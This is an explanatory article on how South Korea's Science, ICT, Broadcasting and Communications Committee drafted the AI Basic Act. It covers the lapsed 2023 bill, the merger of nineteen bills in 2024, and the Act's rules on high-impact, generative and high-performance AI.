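# South Korea's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee and the AI Basic Act

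## The committee and its first AI bill, which lapsed in May 2024

The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, which Koreans call Gwabangwi for short, is the standing committee of South Korea's National Assembly that handles bills on science, telecommunications, broadcasting and artificial intelligence. It put together the country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act (in full, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust), which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The committee's first attempt at such a law passed one vote in February 2023, made no progress for the next fifteen months, and expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

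About twenty of the Assembly's 300 members sit on the committee, and the parties share the seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the chamber. The Democratic Party has therefore outnumbered the conservative People Power Party there since 2020, including during the presidency of People Power's Yoon Suk-yeol. The committee supervises the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, the nuclear safety commission and the space agency. Members question the heads of these bodies at an audit every autumn, and the committee can file a criminal complaint against a witness for contempt of the Assembly.

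A bill has to pass four votes. The first is in a legislative review subcommittee, which examines the text. This is usually where several members' bills on one subject become a "committee alternative", a single bill that the committee proposes in their place. The full committee votes next. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then reviews the wording and the fit with other laws, and the plenary votes last. These later stages can go quickly once the parties agree. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Basic Act passed the full committee on 26 November 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December and the plenary on 26 December. A bill that has not passed all four votes when the Assembly's four-year term ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

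Two chairs matter for the AI law, and both are Democrats. Choi Min-hee took the post in June 2024, and Song Ki-heon succeeded her on 30 June 2026, during a dispute over a different committee. The People Power Party wanted to chair the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, through which almost every other committee's bills must pass. The Democrats kept that chair and split the eighteen chairs 11 to 7 in proportion to the parties' seats, according to *법사위원장 서영교…與, 상임위원장 11곳 선출 강행* (최, 2026). They then elected their eleven chairs, including Song, without the other party. The People Power Party boycotted the July session until the 21st and took up six of its seven chairs on the 23rd, according to *성평등위 제외 상임위원장 모두 선출…후반기 국회 정상화* (유, 2026).

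### Broadcasting, and what it cost the AI bills

Most of the hostility in the committee comes from disputes over broadcasting. In 2024 the Korea Communications Commission, then the regulator, could appoint or nominate the directors who choose the heads of the public broadcasters KBS and MBC. Whoever controlled the commission could therefore influence who ran much of the country's television news, and each party suspected the other of doing so. Members find it harder to compromise on this in a subcommittee than on research subsidies.

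An MBC employee collapsed during the audit of 24 October 2024, and members alleged that Kim Tae-gyu, the commission's acting head, had sworn and spoken of people being killed. A photograph in Asia Economy's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* shows Choi watching the footage before the complaint against Kim for contempt of the Assembly.

The quarrel over broadcasting certainly took up the committee's time, and it seems to have delayed the AI bills by months but lost them few if any votes. The Assembly elected in April 2024 convened at the end of May, but the committee did not hold its first hearing on AI law until 24 September. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) described the hearing as the first significant discussion of the subject in the new term. A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, carried in Daum News' *Legislature still sitting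 on the AI Basic Act (KOR)* (2024), had already blamed "partisan battles" for the stalled bill of the previous term, but it meant the Assembly as a whole and did not single out broadcasting. Barely a month after the October audit, the same committee members approved the AI Basic Act by agreement between the parties.

### Three agencies with a claim on AI

The ministries also disagreed among themselves over who should regulate AI. *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, surveyed their positions in June 2023.

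The science ministry wanted a general law that put it in charge, and it preferred guidance to orders. It had issued ethical standards with ten requirements in December 2020, followed by a checklist and a developers' guide that firms could apply to themselves.

The communications commission was concerned with what algorithms recommended to viewers and readers. In 2021 it published principles for protecting users of AI-based media recommendation services, and a bill of 14 February 2023 would have required providers to report such services to it. In October 2025 a new commission for broadcasting, media and communications replaced it and took over its work in this area.

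The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, answers to a different Assembly committee. In June 2023 its chair, Ko Hak-soo, called for principles-based rules, with stricter treatment for riskier uses and a duty on companies to do their best to protect the people whose data they process. Of the three, the commission had the strongest enforcement record. In April 2021 it fined ScatterLab, the maker of a chatbot called Lee Luda, for training the system on people's messages without proper consent. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) calls this the first time Korean authorities corrected a failure of AI governance under existing law. A February 2023 bill would have let the commission demand a company's algorithm after a personal data leak.

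The privacy commission could act through its own statute without waiting for a general AI law. In March 2023 the Assembly amended that statute to let people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the Assembly passed a further amendment in August 2026 that gives developers a lawful basis for using personal information when the AI serves the public interest. The science ministry had no comparable statute for AI, which helps explain why it pushed so hard for one.

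### Seven bills become one

The OECD dates the first AI bill to July 2020. That is right for the Assembly of 2020–2024, the 21st, but Park and colleagues list two bills to promote the AI industry from the autumn of 2019, both of which lapsed with the 20th. By the end of 2022 the committee had these seven in hand:

| Tabled | Subject of the bill | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | AI research, industrial promotion and ethical responsibility | Lee Sang-min |
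| 3 September 2020 | Promotion of the AI industry | Yang Hyang-ja |
| 29 October 2020 | Basic act on AI technology | Min Hyung-bae |
| 1 July 2021 | Promotion of AI and a foundation for trust | Jung Pil-mo |
| 19 July 2021 | Artificial intelligence | Lee Yong-bin |
| 24 November 2021 | Algorithms and artificial intelligence | Yoon Young-chan |
| 7 December 2022 | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust | Yoon Doo-hyun |

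The bills did not fit together well. Nearly three quarters of Lee Yong-bin's bill dealt with promotion, and it required developers only to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, with no sanction if they did not. Yoon Young-chan's bill, four months later, followed the European Union's draft AI Act much more closely. It proposed binding duties for developers and operators of high-risk AI, rights for users, and a deliberative committee. Yoon Doo-hyun's bill kept the high-risk category but reduced the duties, and it introduced the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which became central to the debate that followed.

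Under that principle a company could develop and release an AI service without prior permission, and the state would step in only if something went wrong. Park and colleagues trace the principle's wording to Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation of 2018, which already favoured this approach for new technology in general.

In February 2023 the committee's members merged the seven bills, and its subcommittee passed the merged bill. This was the first of four votes the bill needed, and it never cleared another. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry* reports instead that the full committee passed the bill on 14 February. But 박 (2023), in *인공지능의 FATE(공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점*, a brief for the Assembly's research service, attributes the vote to the subcommittee, as do Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Research on AI Policy and Issues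 in key Areas in South Korea*. Chang, Lee and colleagues add that civil society groups then asked the full committee not to take up the bill, which would have made no sense if it had already voted.

The bill's exact contents are hard to establish because the original text was still not public when Park and colleagues finished their article in the spring of 2024, but its main provisions are clear. The government would write a basic plan for AI, set up an AI committee and give ethical principles a basis in law. AI in areas that affect human life and safety would count as "high-risk". According to a summary by the legal information service DataGuidance, operators of high-risk AI would have to give notice before using it and take measures to make it reliable.

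For the high-risk domains themselves, Yoon Young-chan's bill, one of the seven, gives the fullest list:

- AI related to human life
- biometric identification
- the running of major infrastructure such as transport, water, gas, heating and electricity
- hiring, staff evaluation and job placement
- essential services such as emergency response and loan ratings
- state powers that could violate fundamental rights, such as investigation and prosecution
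- immigration, asylum and border control

The merged bill may not have copied every item on this list, but it clearly resembles the EU's approach. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, by the law professor Sangchul Park (2023), counts South Korea, Canada and Brazil among the countries that modelled their bills on the EU's. The Korean bill shares the EU's structure of one law for all sectors with a high-risk tier, but not its enforcement. Byoung-il Oh of the digital rights group Jinbonet, writing for the Association for Progressive Communications, objected that the merged bill had no penalties for providers and no remedies for people harmed by AI. He also wrote that it placed no obligations on providers to control risk. That goes too far if the text included the notice and reliability duties, though without penalties those duties would give people little protection.

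### The case for the bill and the case against

The government's argument was about competition with the United States and China, which were ahead in AI. According to Shin & Kim, officials feared that a law built around regulation would put the country's "AI sovereignty" at risk. Korean companies such as Naver and Kakao were building their own large models, and industry's supporters argued that Europe regulated AI because it had fallen behind. A second argument was that, without a statute, companies could not know what a later government might forbid. One industry source told Asia Economy, in *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, that if new rules forced a company to close a service, the company's survival would be in doubt.

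This second argument is in tension with "allow first, regulate later". A company that wants to know the rules before it invests is little reassured by a promise that the state will write them after something goes wrong.

The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, had argued the opposite for years. *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*, by the reporter Cheol-eung Park, notes that the Commission had asked for rights protections in one of the 2019 bills. In May 2022 it published human rights guidelines for AI. Its opinion on the merged bill dates from July 2023, and on 21 August it recommended to the Speaker that the Assembly remove "allow first, regulate later" and add provisions to prevent and regulate discrimination and other human rights violations. These provisions were to include human rights impact assessments, which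 check whom a system might harm and how.

The Commission objected to the bill's logic as well as its tone. A state that means to regulate afterwards needs inspectors, powers of investigation and sanctions. That same July, the Assembly's research service advised introducing controls step by step, because nobody could foresee how far the technology would go, but it also wanted the government to build up its capacity to verify, investigate and enforce. The merged bill followed the advice on gradual controls but did little to build that capacity.

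Civil society groups made the same complaint. After the science ministry answered their opinion paper on 26 April 2023, they sent a rebuttal, and in November they presented their own draft bill at a public forum. The ministry eventually agreed to remove the principle. Chang and colleagues say that it changed nothing else of substance, and that officials told companies in closed meetings that they had "minimally incorporated" the opposing views. Chang and colleagues campaigned against the bill, so their account of the closed meetings deserves some caution. Their claim about the text is more credible, because the People Power Party's bill in the next Assembly also omitted the principle and otherwise differed little from the merged one. Asia Economy still listed priority approval and later regulation among the bill's contents on the day it lapsed, so the deletion does not seem to have reached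 the version before the committee.

### The lapse and the Seoul summit

By then, industry opposed the bill's high-risk requirements and civil society opposed its permissive principle. Park and colleagues give this double opposition as the reason the bill stalled. Other members had meanwhile introduced stricter bills. One from 2023 would have banned some kinds of AI and punished violations as crimes, though it also had a clause on allowing first and regulating later. After the general election of April 2024, the outgoing members had a few weeks to settle these disagreements, but the bill lapsed in May with them unresolved.

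The science ministry tried to use the AI Seoul Summit as a deadline for passing the bill. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit, the successor to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the ministry co-hosted the session for digital ministers. The Assembly held its last plenary on 28 May without voting on the bill, which lapsed when the term ended the next day.

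The summit had effects, though not on the bill. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to network their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. South Korea announced that it would set up an institute too. The idea may slightly predate the summit, since Sangchul Park cites a science ministry policy announcement of February 2024 for it. The government had now made an international commitment to a body that had no basis in Korean statute until the AI Basic Act supplied one. The hosts also added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, which had been about safety at Bletchley. This was close to the balance the science ministry wanted at home.

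Only one of the seven sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the new Assembly. Asia Economy expected a replacement bill to take considerable time because it would need agreement between the parties and face the same objections from civic groups. Members began introducing new AI bills as soon as the Assembly opened, and within six months the committee had merged nineteen of them.

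## How nineteen bills became one law in 2024

The governing People Power Party supplied five of the nineteen bills and the opposition twelve, and members from the two sides sponsored the last two jointly. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) gives the lead sponsors:

- People Power Party: Jeong Jeom-sig, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae June-young, Jeong Hee-yong
- Opposition: Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hai-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee
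- Joint: Cho Seung-lae, Lee In-seon

Choi Min-hee chaired the committee that had to merge her own bill with eighteen others. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts twenty bills, but the names above total nineteen. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, the Assembly debated and merged the bills over four years. That period includes the earlier bills that lapsed.

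### Bills with a common skeleton

Most of the nineteen bills were similar, which made them easier to merge. Four civil society groups, among them Jinbonet and the lawyers' association Minbyun, compared eleven of them in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion dated 31 October. Eight of the eleven had nearly the same list of high-risk fields, from energy supply to loan assessments, and gave companies in those fields much the same duties, such as managing risk, keeping records and having a person oversee the system.

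When the bills differed, members of the same party were often on different sides. Five of the eleven put a national AI committee under the president and five put it under the prime minister. Each group had two sponsors from the People Power Party and three from the Democratic Party.

A few bills had ideas of their own:

| Sponsor | What set the bill apart | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon Chil-seung (Democratic) | A ban on some kinds of AI | Left out |
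| Hwang Hee (Democratic) | Users' rights to an explanation and to object | Duties on companies to give notice and plan explanations; no right to object |
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic) | Reporting duties for high-risk general-purpose models | No such category; large systems owe safety duties |
| Jeong Jeom-sig (People Power) | Safety duties for generative AI trained with a lot of computing power | Kept and widened, in Article 32 |
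| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic) | A duty to try to assess AI's impact | Kept, in Article 35 |
| Jo In-cheol (Democratic) | An emergency stop for AI products | No article on it |

Hwang's bill gave individuals the strongest rights. A user of high-risk AI could demand an explanation, object to the service or refuse it, and ask for the relevant records. If the company refused to provide the records, the user could apply for an order compelling it to. The groups welcomed this but pointed out that when a welfare office uses AI to decide on a claim, the office is arguably the "user", so the claimant might have no rights. The Act turns most of Hwang's proposal into duties on companies. They must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and companies offering high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining its results. High-impact AI is the Act's term for systems in listed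 fields that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

Kim Woo-young's bill was the only one of the eleven to define general-purpose models, the large systems behind many different services. It required their makers to report on training data, safety tests and cybersecurity, but not to label what the models produced. Jeong's bill addressed the same systems through the computing power used to train them. It covered generative AI above a threshold set by decree and required providers to reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor for accidents. The committee chose Jeong's approach but did not limit it to generative AI.

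The Act does not exclude models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. On the day of the full committee's vote, the reporter Choonsik Yoo (2024) had expected that it would, in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*. Whether the safety duties applied to those models depended on the threshold, which the Assembly left to the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that specifies the Act's numbers and procedures.

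Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024) counts eleven AI bills on 28 October. The other eight therefore arrived less than four weeks before the merger, too late for the committee's September hearing and for the groups' comparison. Their late arrival matters for the argument over the investigation power, because none of the first eleven bills included it.

### From the hearing to the plenary vote

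At the hearing on 24 September, experts disagreed over whether the law should put promotion or regulation first. The Korea Times reported that Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, argued for a minimal set of standards. He became science minister in July 2025, which put him in charge of the law. Two days after the hearing, the government launched a National AI Committee chaired by President Yoon, which more or less settled that such a body would answer to the president rather than the prime minister.

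The parties' policy chiefs agreed on the law on 13 November, and the legislative review subcommittee merged the bills and passed the result on the 21st. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* shows that the AI bill was less contentious than other business that day. The subcommittee also voted to abolish a law on mobile phone subsidies, and Park Chung-kwon of the People Power Party complained that the replacement rules were even stricter. The full committee approved the AI bill unanimously on 26 November, and Asia Economy expected a plenary vote as early as the 28th.

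That vote did not take place. On 3 December Yoon declared martial law, which the Assembly voted down within hours, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the AI bill on 17 December and approved it that morning. The plenary passed it on 26 December with 260 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions, according to Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The Assembly impeached the acting president the next day.

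The law professor Kyoungjin Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, remarks on this "overwhelming bipartisan support" during the turmoil. Timing probably explains most of it, because the parties had finished bargaining a week before martial law and the two remaining votes required no new negotiation. If the subcommittee had still been arguing over the text on 3 December, the bill might well have waited for the next president.

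Neither side had much reason to back out, either. The science ministry wanted the law, and the opposition had written most of the bills. In August, Kwon Chil-seung, a former minister for small businesses, had predicted in Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* that the opposition would not reject the subject of AI outright. He also argued that having no rules was a bigger risk for industry than having rules that left each side somewhat dissatisfied.

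Local funding was also at stake. The southwestern city of Gwangju had spent 426.5 billion won since 2020 on an AI cluster and planned a second phase worth 900 billion won. Smart City Korea's *National Assembly Regional Balanced Development Forum Gwangju Regional Meeting Held* (2024) reports that members of both parties promised the city in September to secure funds and pass an AI industry law. Jo In-cheol, who represents part of Gwangju, included support for AI clusters and demonstration sites in his bill, and Asia Economy's *Jo Incheol* links both provisions to continuing the city's projects. The Act has one article on AI clusters and another on demonstration sites.

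### The deepfake scandal

In late August 2024, Korean media exposed Telegram chat rooms where users shared sexual deepfakes (fake images made with AI) of women and girls they knew. Many of the victims were school pupils and students. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the scandal among the AI harms that motivated the law.

The Act's rule on deepfakes did not come from the scandal, though the scandal surely made inaction harder to defend. The rule, in Article 31, requires companies to make clear when AI produced sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from reality. Six of the eleven bills had notice and labelling duties for generative AI, and three of those, by Ahn, Jeong and Min, predated the scandal. The civil society opinion, written two months after the scandal, made its case for regulation with examples other than deepfakes. It cited a bank that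 had dismissed 240 call centre workers after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot that had crushed a worker after mistaking him for a box.

The rule would also have done little for the victims, because it applies to companies that provide AI products and services, not to a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate. The Assembly dealt with that conduct through criminal law, and in September 2024 it made possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime.

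### What both parties wanted

Only six of the Act's 43 articles, Articles 31 to 36, deal mainly with what companies must do. Most of the others set up institutions or provide for government support, and those articles had broad backing.

The president chairs the National AI Committee, and Shin & Kim note that most of its members must come from the private sector. After the president who founded it left office, the next government relaunched it in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes as an enlarged body. Of the eleven bills, only Ahn's and Jeong's provided for an AI Safety Institute, but the civil society groups supported the idea, and it became Article 12.

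The science ministry must draw up a national AI plan every three years. The ministry and the Strategy Committee issued the first one, for 2026 to 2028, in February 2026. The plan is meant to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers and covers twelve fields, including computing infrastructure, AI models, skilled workers and regulatory reform.

The act's support for industry is mostly practical. The ministry can fund projects that produce training data, and it must build a system that gives companies access to such data. The state may give money and administrative help to data centres, which are meant to be open to smaller companies too. Separate articles cover small firms and start-ups, and CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) also mentions incentives for foreign AI experts to come to South Korea.

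The Act relies on persuasion to promote ethical AI. Article 27 lets the government issue ethical principles, which it did on 21 August 2026. The principles are described as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI, and they cover concerns about over-reliance on AI, job losses and fair payment for the data and creative works used in training. Article 28 lets companies and other organisations set up their own ethics committees. Companies offering high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess its effect on basic rights, and public bodies are to favour assessed products when they buy. That preference may influence companies that sell to the state more than the ethical principles do.

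The civil society groups doubted that this required a new law. An existing statute on digital policy already allowed the state to promote new technology, and the science ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. The groups also objected that all eleven bills put the science ministry in charge of the law. They thought the ministry cared about industry and had little expertise in safety or human rights, and they wanted an independent authority instead.

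In its press release on the day of passage, the ministry answered with the old argument that the law would give companies certainty, and added that it would encourage large investments. Those are fair reasons to have a law, but they do not explain why the ministry that promotes the industry should also police it.

### The missing ban

Kwon's bill would have banned AI that seriously violated or threatened human dignity, peace or safety. The subcommittee left the ban out because industry feared excessive regulation, according to Asia Economy.

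The civil society groups had cited the European Union in arguing for a ban. The EU prohibits practices such as social scoring and building face databases from pictures scraped off the internet, and companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Some people replied that AI was at too early a stage for bans. The groups disagreed. They thought an early ban would be easier on industry than a late one, because companies would fight to keep a product once they had invested in it.

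They were right about the timing, but Kwon's version of the ban was badly designed. It left the list of banned systems entirely to the enforcement decree, so a government that disliked the ban could have kept the list very short. The bill itself set out the exceptions, which were broad. With the national committee's approval, developers and users could have gone ahead with banned AI to look for missing children, prevent terrorist attacks, catch criminals or answer a request from investigators. These exceptions would have covered most police uses. Companies would also have faced a ban without knowing what it covered, which is the kind of uncertainty Kwon wanted to remove. The groups therefore asked the committee to name the banned systems in the law and write narrow exceptions for each, but the committee removed the ban altogether.

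### Defence and national security

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee debated the other disputes on 17 December. Under Article 4, the law does not apply to AI developed or used only for defence or national security, and a presidential decree determines which systems qualify. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, objected that this amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He asked whether the exemption could cover tracking lawmakers' locations during the declaration of martial law two weeks earlier, which he called an insurrection. He also proposed classifying defence AI as high-impact.

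According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Minister Yoo Sang-im replied that the AI Basic Act was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate law for defence if needed.

Exempting defence is not unusual, and the EU's AI Act does the same. Kim's stronger point was that a president who misused AI in the name of security would also be the person whose decree defines security AI, and after 3 December that worry was no longer far-fetched. The word "only" gives some protection, since a system that also has civilian uses stays under the law. But Yoo's answer meant that defence AI would have no rules of this kind until the Assembly wrote some, while the government's 2026 AI plan names defence as one of the twelve fields it wants to develop.

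### The power to investigate

Article 40 lets the science ministry open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a violation, or when somebody reports one. Officials can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and examine its records. If they confirm a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party protested that this power was in the committee alternative but not in the bills behind it, and that adding new content this way was bad lawmaking. The civil society comparison supports him on the eleven bills it covers. Jo's, Han's and Kim Woo-young's bills included a power to recommend that companies comply, and none of the eleven went further. One of the eight later bills may have. A committee alternative is formally a new bill, so the committee was free to add the power, but it did so after the public hearing,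 and the companies concerned had little chance to comment. Industry representatives raised the matter at another committee hearing in February 2025, after the Act had become law, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

The case for the ministry's power to investigate is much stronger on substance. The Act imposes fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, for only three violations: failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, and disobeying a ministry order. A company that does not label AI-generated content or neglects its safety duties is fined only if it also disobeys an order. Without investigations, the ministry would have had no orders to give, and those duties would have been as unenforceable as the ones in the bill that lapsed.

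### The request for training data lists

At the same meeting, Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked to add a paragraph to the transparency article that would have required companies to disclose a list of the data they had used to train generative AI. The civil society groups had asked for something similar in October, arguing that writers, artists and people whose personal data a company had used cannot defend their rights if they do not know what went into a model.

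The Democrat Kim Hyun called the request "unacceptable". She argued that a new paragraph was unnecessary because other laws with special provisions already take precedence over the AI Basic Act. Yoo added that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had settled the matter between the ministries that morning, and that the director seemed to have bypassed her superiors.

Yoo addressed only procedure. Kim addressed the merits, but giving way to other laws helps copyright holders only if one of those laws requires disclosure. The Act itself calls for an overview of training data only as part of the plan for explaining high-impact AI. This would usually not help a novelist who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on her books, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-impact AI.

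## High-impact AI and the other categories the law regulates

The AI Basic Act's duties apply to three categories of AI: high-impact, generative and high-performance. A very large model that assesses loan applications could be both high-performance and high-impact, and the Stimson Center notes that such a system would have to meet both sets of rules. Whether a company has duties under the Act depends on the definitions in Article 2, which neither industry nor civil society likes.

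### Operators, users and affected people

The Act defines an AI system, in CSET's translation, as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" for a given objective, with some autonomy and adaptability. This covers nearly every commercial AI product, so it does little to limit the Act's scope, and the definitions of the people involved matter much more.

An AI business operator can be a company, another organisation, an individual or a state body. It can be a developer, which builds AI and provides it to others, a deployer, which offers a product or service that runs on a developer's AI, or both. Shin & Kim, summarising a science ministry guideline, give Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers and Wrtn Technologies, which runs an AI writing service, as a likely deployer.

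A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service. A studio that makes a film with OpenAI's video generator Sora is a user, because it offers its audience a film rather than an AI service. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. When a hospital buys an AI diagnostic tool, the hospital is the user and the patient is an affected person. The Act places its duties almost entirely on operators rather than users.

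### The test for high-impact AI

AI is high-impact if it operates in a field on the Act's list and may also significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The fields are:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- systems for providing and using health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
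- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school
- any other field that the enforcement decree adds

The government could have added fields when it wrote the decree but chose not to. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* interprets this as a clear sign that the government did not want to expand oversight.

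An AI system does not count as high-impact just because it is used in a listed field. An electricity company's chatbot for billing questions operates in the energy sector but probably endangers nobody. Under the decree, the assessment considers the field of use, the effect on basic rights, and how severe and frequent the harm could be. A Korean lawyer's checklist, *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), adds whether the harm is reversible. It also advises companies to record the inputs, the outputs and the people affected, since one can tell little about a model's use from its name alone.

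Article 33 requires operators to make this assessment themselves before releasing a product. If they are still unsure, they can ask the science minister for a ruling. Baker Botts, a law firm that reviewed the draft rules, says that expert committees may advise on these requests and that the courts would settle any dispute.

Companies don't have to ask the ministry whether a product is high-impact. A company that already considers its product high-impact can carry out the duties without asking. A company that would rather treat its product as ordinary also has little reason to ask, and the ministry may learn of that product only when somebody complains.

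### What Article 34 requires

An operator that offers high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risks and another for protecting users. It must also plan how to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in general terms, the training data. People must supervise the system, and the operator must keep documents showing the steps it has taken. The National AI Strategy Committee can add other measures.

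Article 27 of the decree requires operators to post the main points of their plans on a website or at their offices, with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI. They may leave out trade secrets, and they must keep their evidence for five years.

The ministry can specify the measures in more detail but can only recommend that operators follow those details. Its guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), is fairly lenient. Existing staff may take on risk management alongside other work, nobody has to watch the system around the clock, and a general explanation is enough for outputs that matter little.

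### A rejected job applicant

The ministry's guideline contains a sample compliance file for AI-Career, a fictional hiring system that reads CVs, analyses recorded interviews and decides who gets the job. A vendor might sell such a tool to an employer, who then uses it to screen applicants and turns somebody down.

The vendor is an operator because it develops and provides the AI. The tool is high-impact because hiring is on the list and a rejection can seriously affect a person's rights. The vendor must therefore notify its users in advance and take all the measures in Article 34. It should also try to assess the tool's effect on basic rights.

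The employer's position is less clear. On the Act's wording it looks like a user, because it receives an AI product and does not offer one to anybody. Yet the sample file refers to the vendor's client companies as deployers. A great deal depends on which is right:

| Duty | If the employer is a user | If the employer is a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The vendor tells the employer; nobody has to tell the applicant | The employer must tell its own users, who arguably include applicants |
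| Plans for risk, explanation and user protection | The vendor's duty | Also the employer's duty, though it can rely on the vendor's measures if it does not significantly change the tool |
| Human supervision and records | The vendor's duty | Also the employer's duty |

The Act's wording favours the first reading, and the guideline is not binding. But that reading has the odd consequence that the vendor must arrange human supervision of a tool whose results another company acts on, while that company has no duties under Article 34.

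The applicant is an affected person on either reading. Article 3(2) gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the logic behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. The right is weak because a refusal to explain under Article 3(2) is not among the violations that DLA Piper lists as open to investigation by the ministry. The ministry could act against a vendor that had no plan for explanations, which falls under Article 34, but that would not necessarily get this applicant an explanation.

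A company that copies the sample file would offer applicants more than the Act clearly requires. Under the file, applicants can ask for an explanation or a review, and the vendor's staff then retrieve the data, check the result and send the passages that influenced the score.

Data protection law gives the applicant a firmer claim. The 2023 amendment lets people refuse fully automated decisions as well as demand an explanation of them, as the law firm Hwawoo explains in *자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준 행정예고* (2024). The claim is against the organisation that processes the personal data, which would normally include the employer, so the employer's status under the AI Basic Act does not matter.

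The right to refuse has a weak point, which is that it covers only "fully automated" decisions. AI-Career makes the final decision by itself, so the right should apply. However, under the same sample file, clients must never reject anyone on the tool's result alone. An employer that obeys and has a recruiter confirm each rejection is no longer making fully automated decisions, so the applicant may lose the right to refuse. The employer could argue this even if the recruiter merely clicks "confirm".

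Article 34 offers little help to an applicant who suspects discrimination. The guideline marks which items in an existing government checklist for trustworthy AI relate to operators' duties. It marks the checks for removing bias from training data, models and code as unrelated, though it keeps a procedure for raising alerts about prejudice and discrimination. The sample file schedules a monthly comparison of results by sex, age and ethnicity but doesn't specify how large a gap would be too large.

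### Labels for generative AI

Generative AI is AI that produces text, sound, images and other content by imitating the structure of its input data. Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label its output.

According to CCIA (2025), a technology trade association that commented on the draft decree, operators could give the advance notice on the product, in the terms of service, on the user's screen or at the place where they offer the service. They could label outputs with a visible mark or one that only machines can read. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* adds that the draft allowed invisible watermarks.

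Platforms can scan for an invisible watermark, and it is less likely to annoy customers than a logo on every picture, but a person looking at the picture cannot see it. The rule on deepfakes is therefore stricter and requires that users be able to recognise clearly that AI made the content. The operator must also consider users' age and physical or social circumstances. Artistic and creative works must carry a label too, but in a way that does not spoil them for the audience.

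The draft exempted products whose use of AI is obvious and systems a company uses only for internal business. It also let the minister define further exceptions.

Most people who publish AI content are outside these rules. A studio that makes a film with Sora has no labelling duty because it is a user, and OpenAI must label the content. If the studio crops out a visible mark before releasing the film, Article 31 does not require the studio to restore it.

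### High-performance AI and the compute threshold

Article 32 covers the most powerful models. According to BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, a model must meet all three conditions in the decree. It must have been trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers), use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights. Article 32 therefore does not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, even if it is highly advanced.

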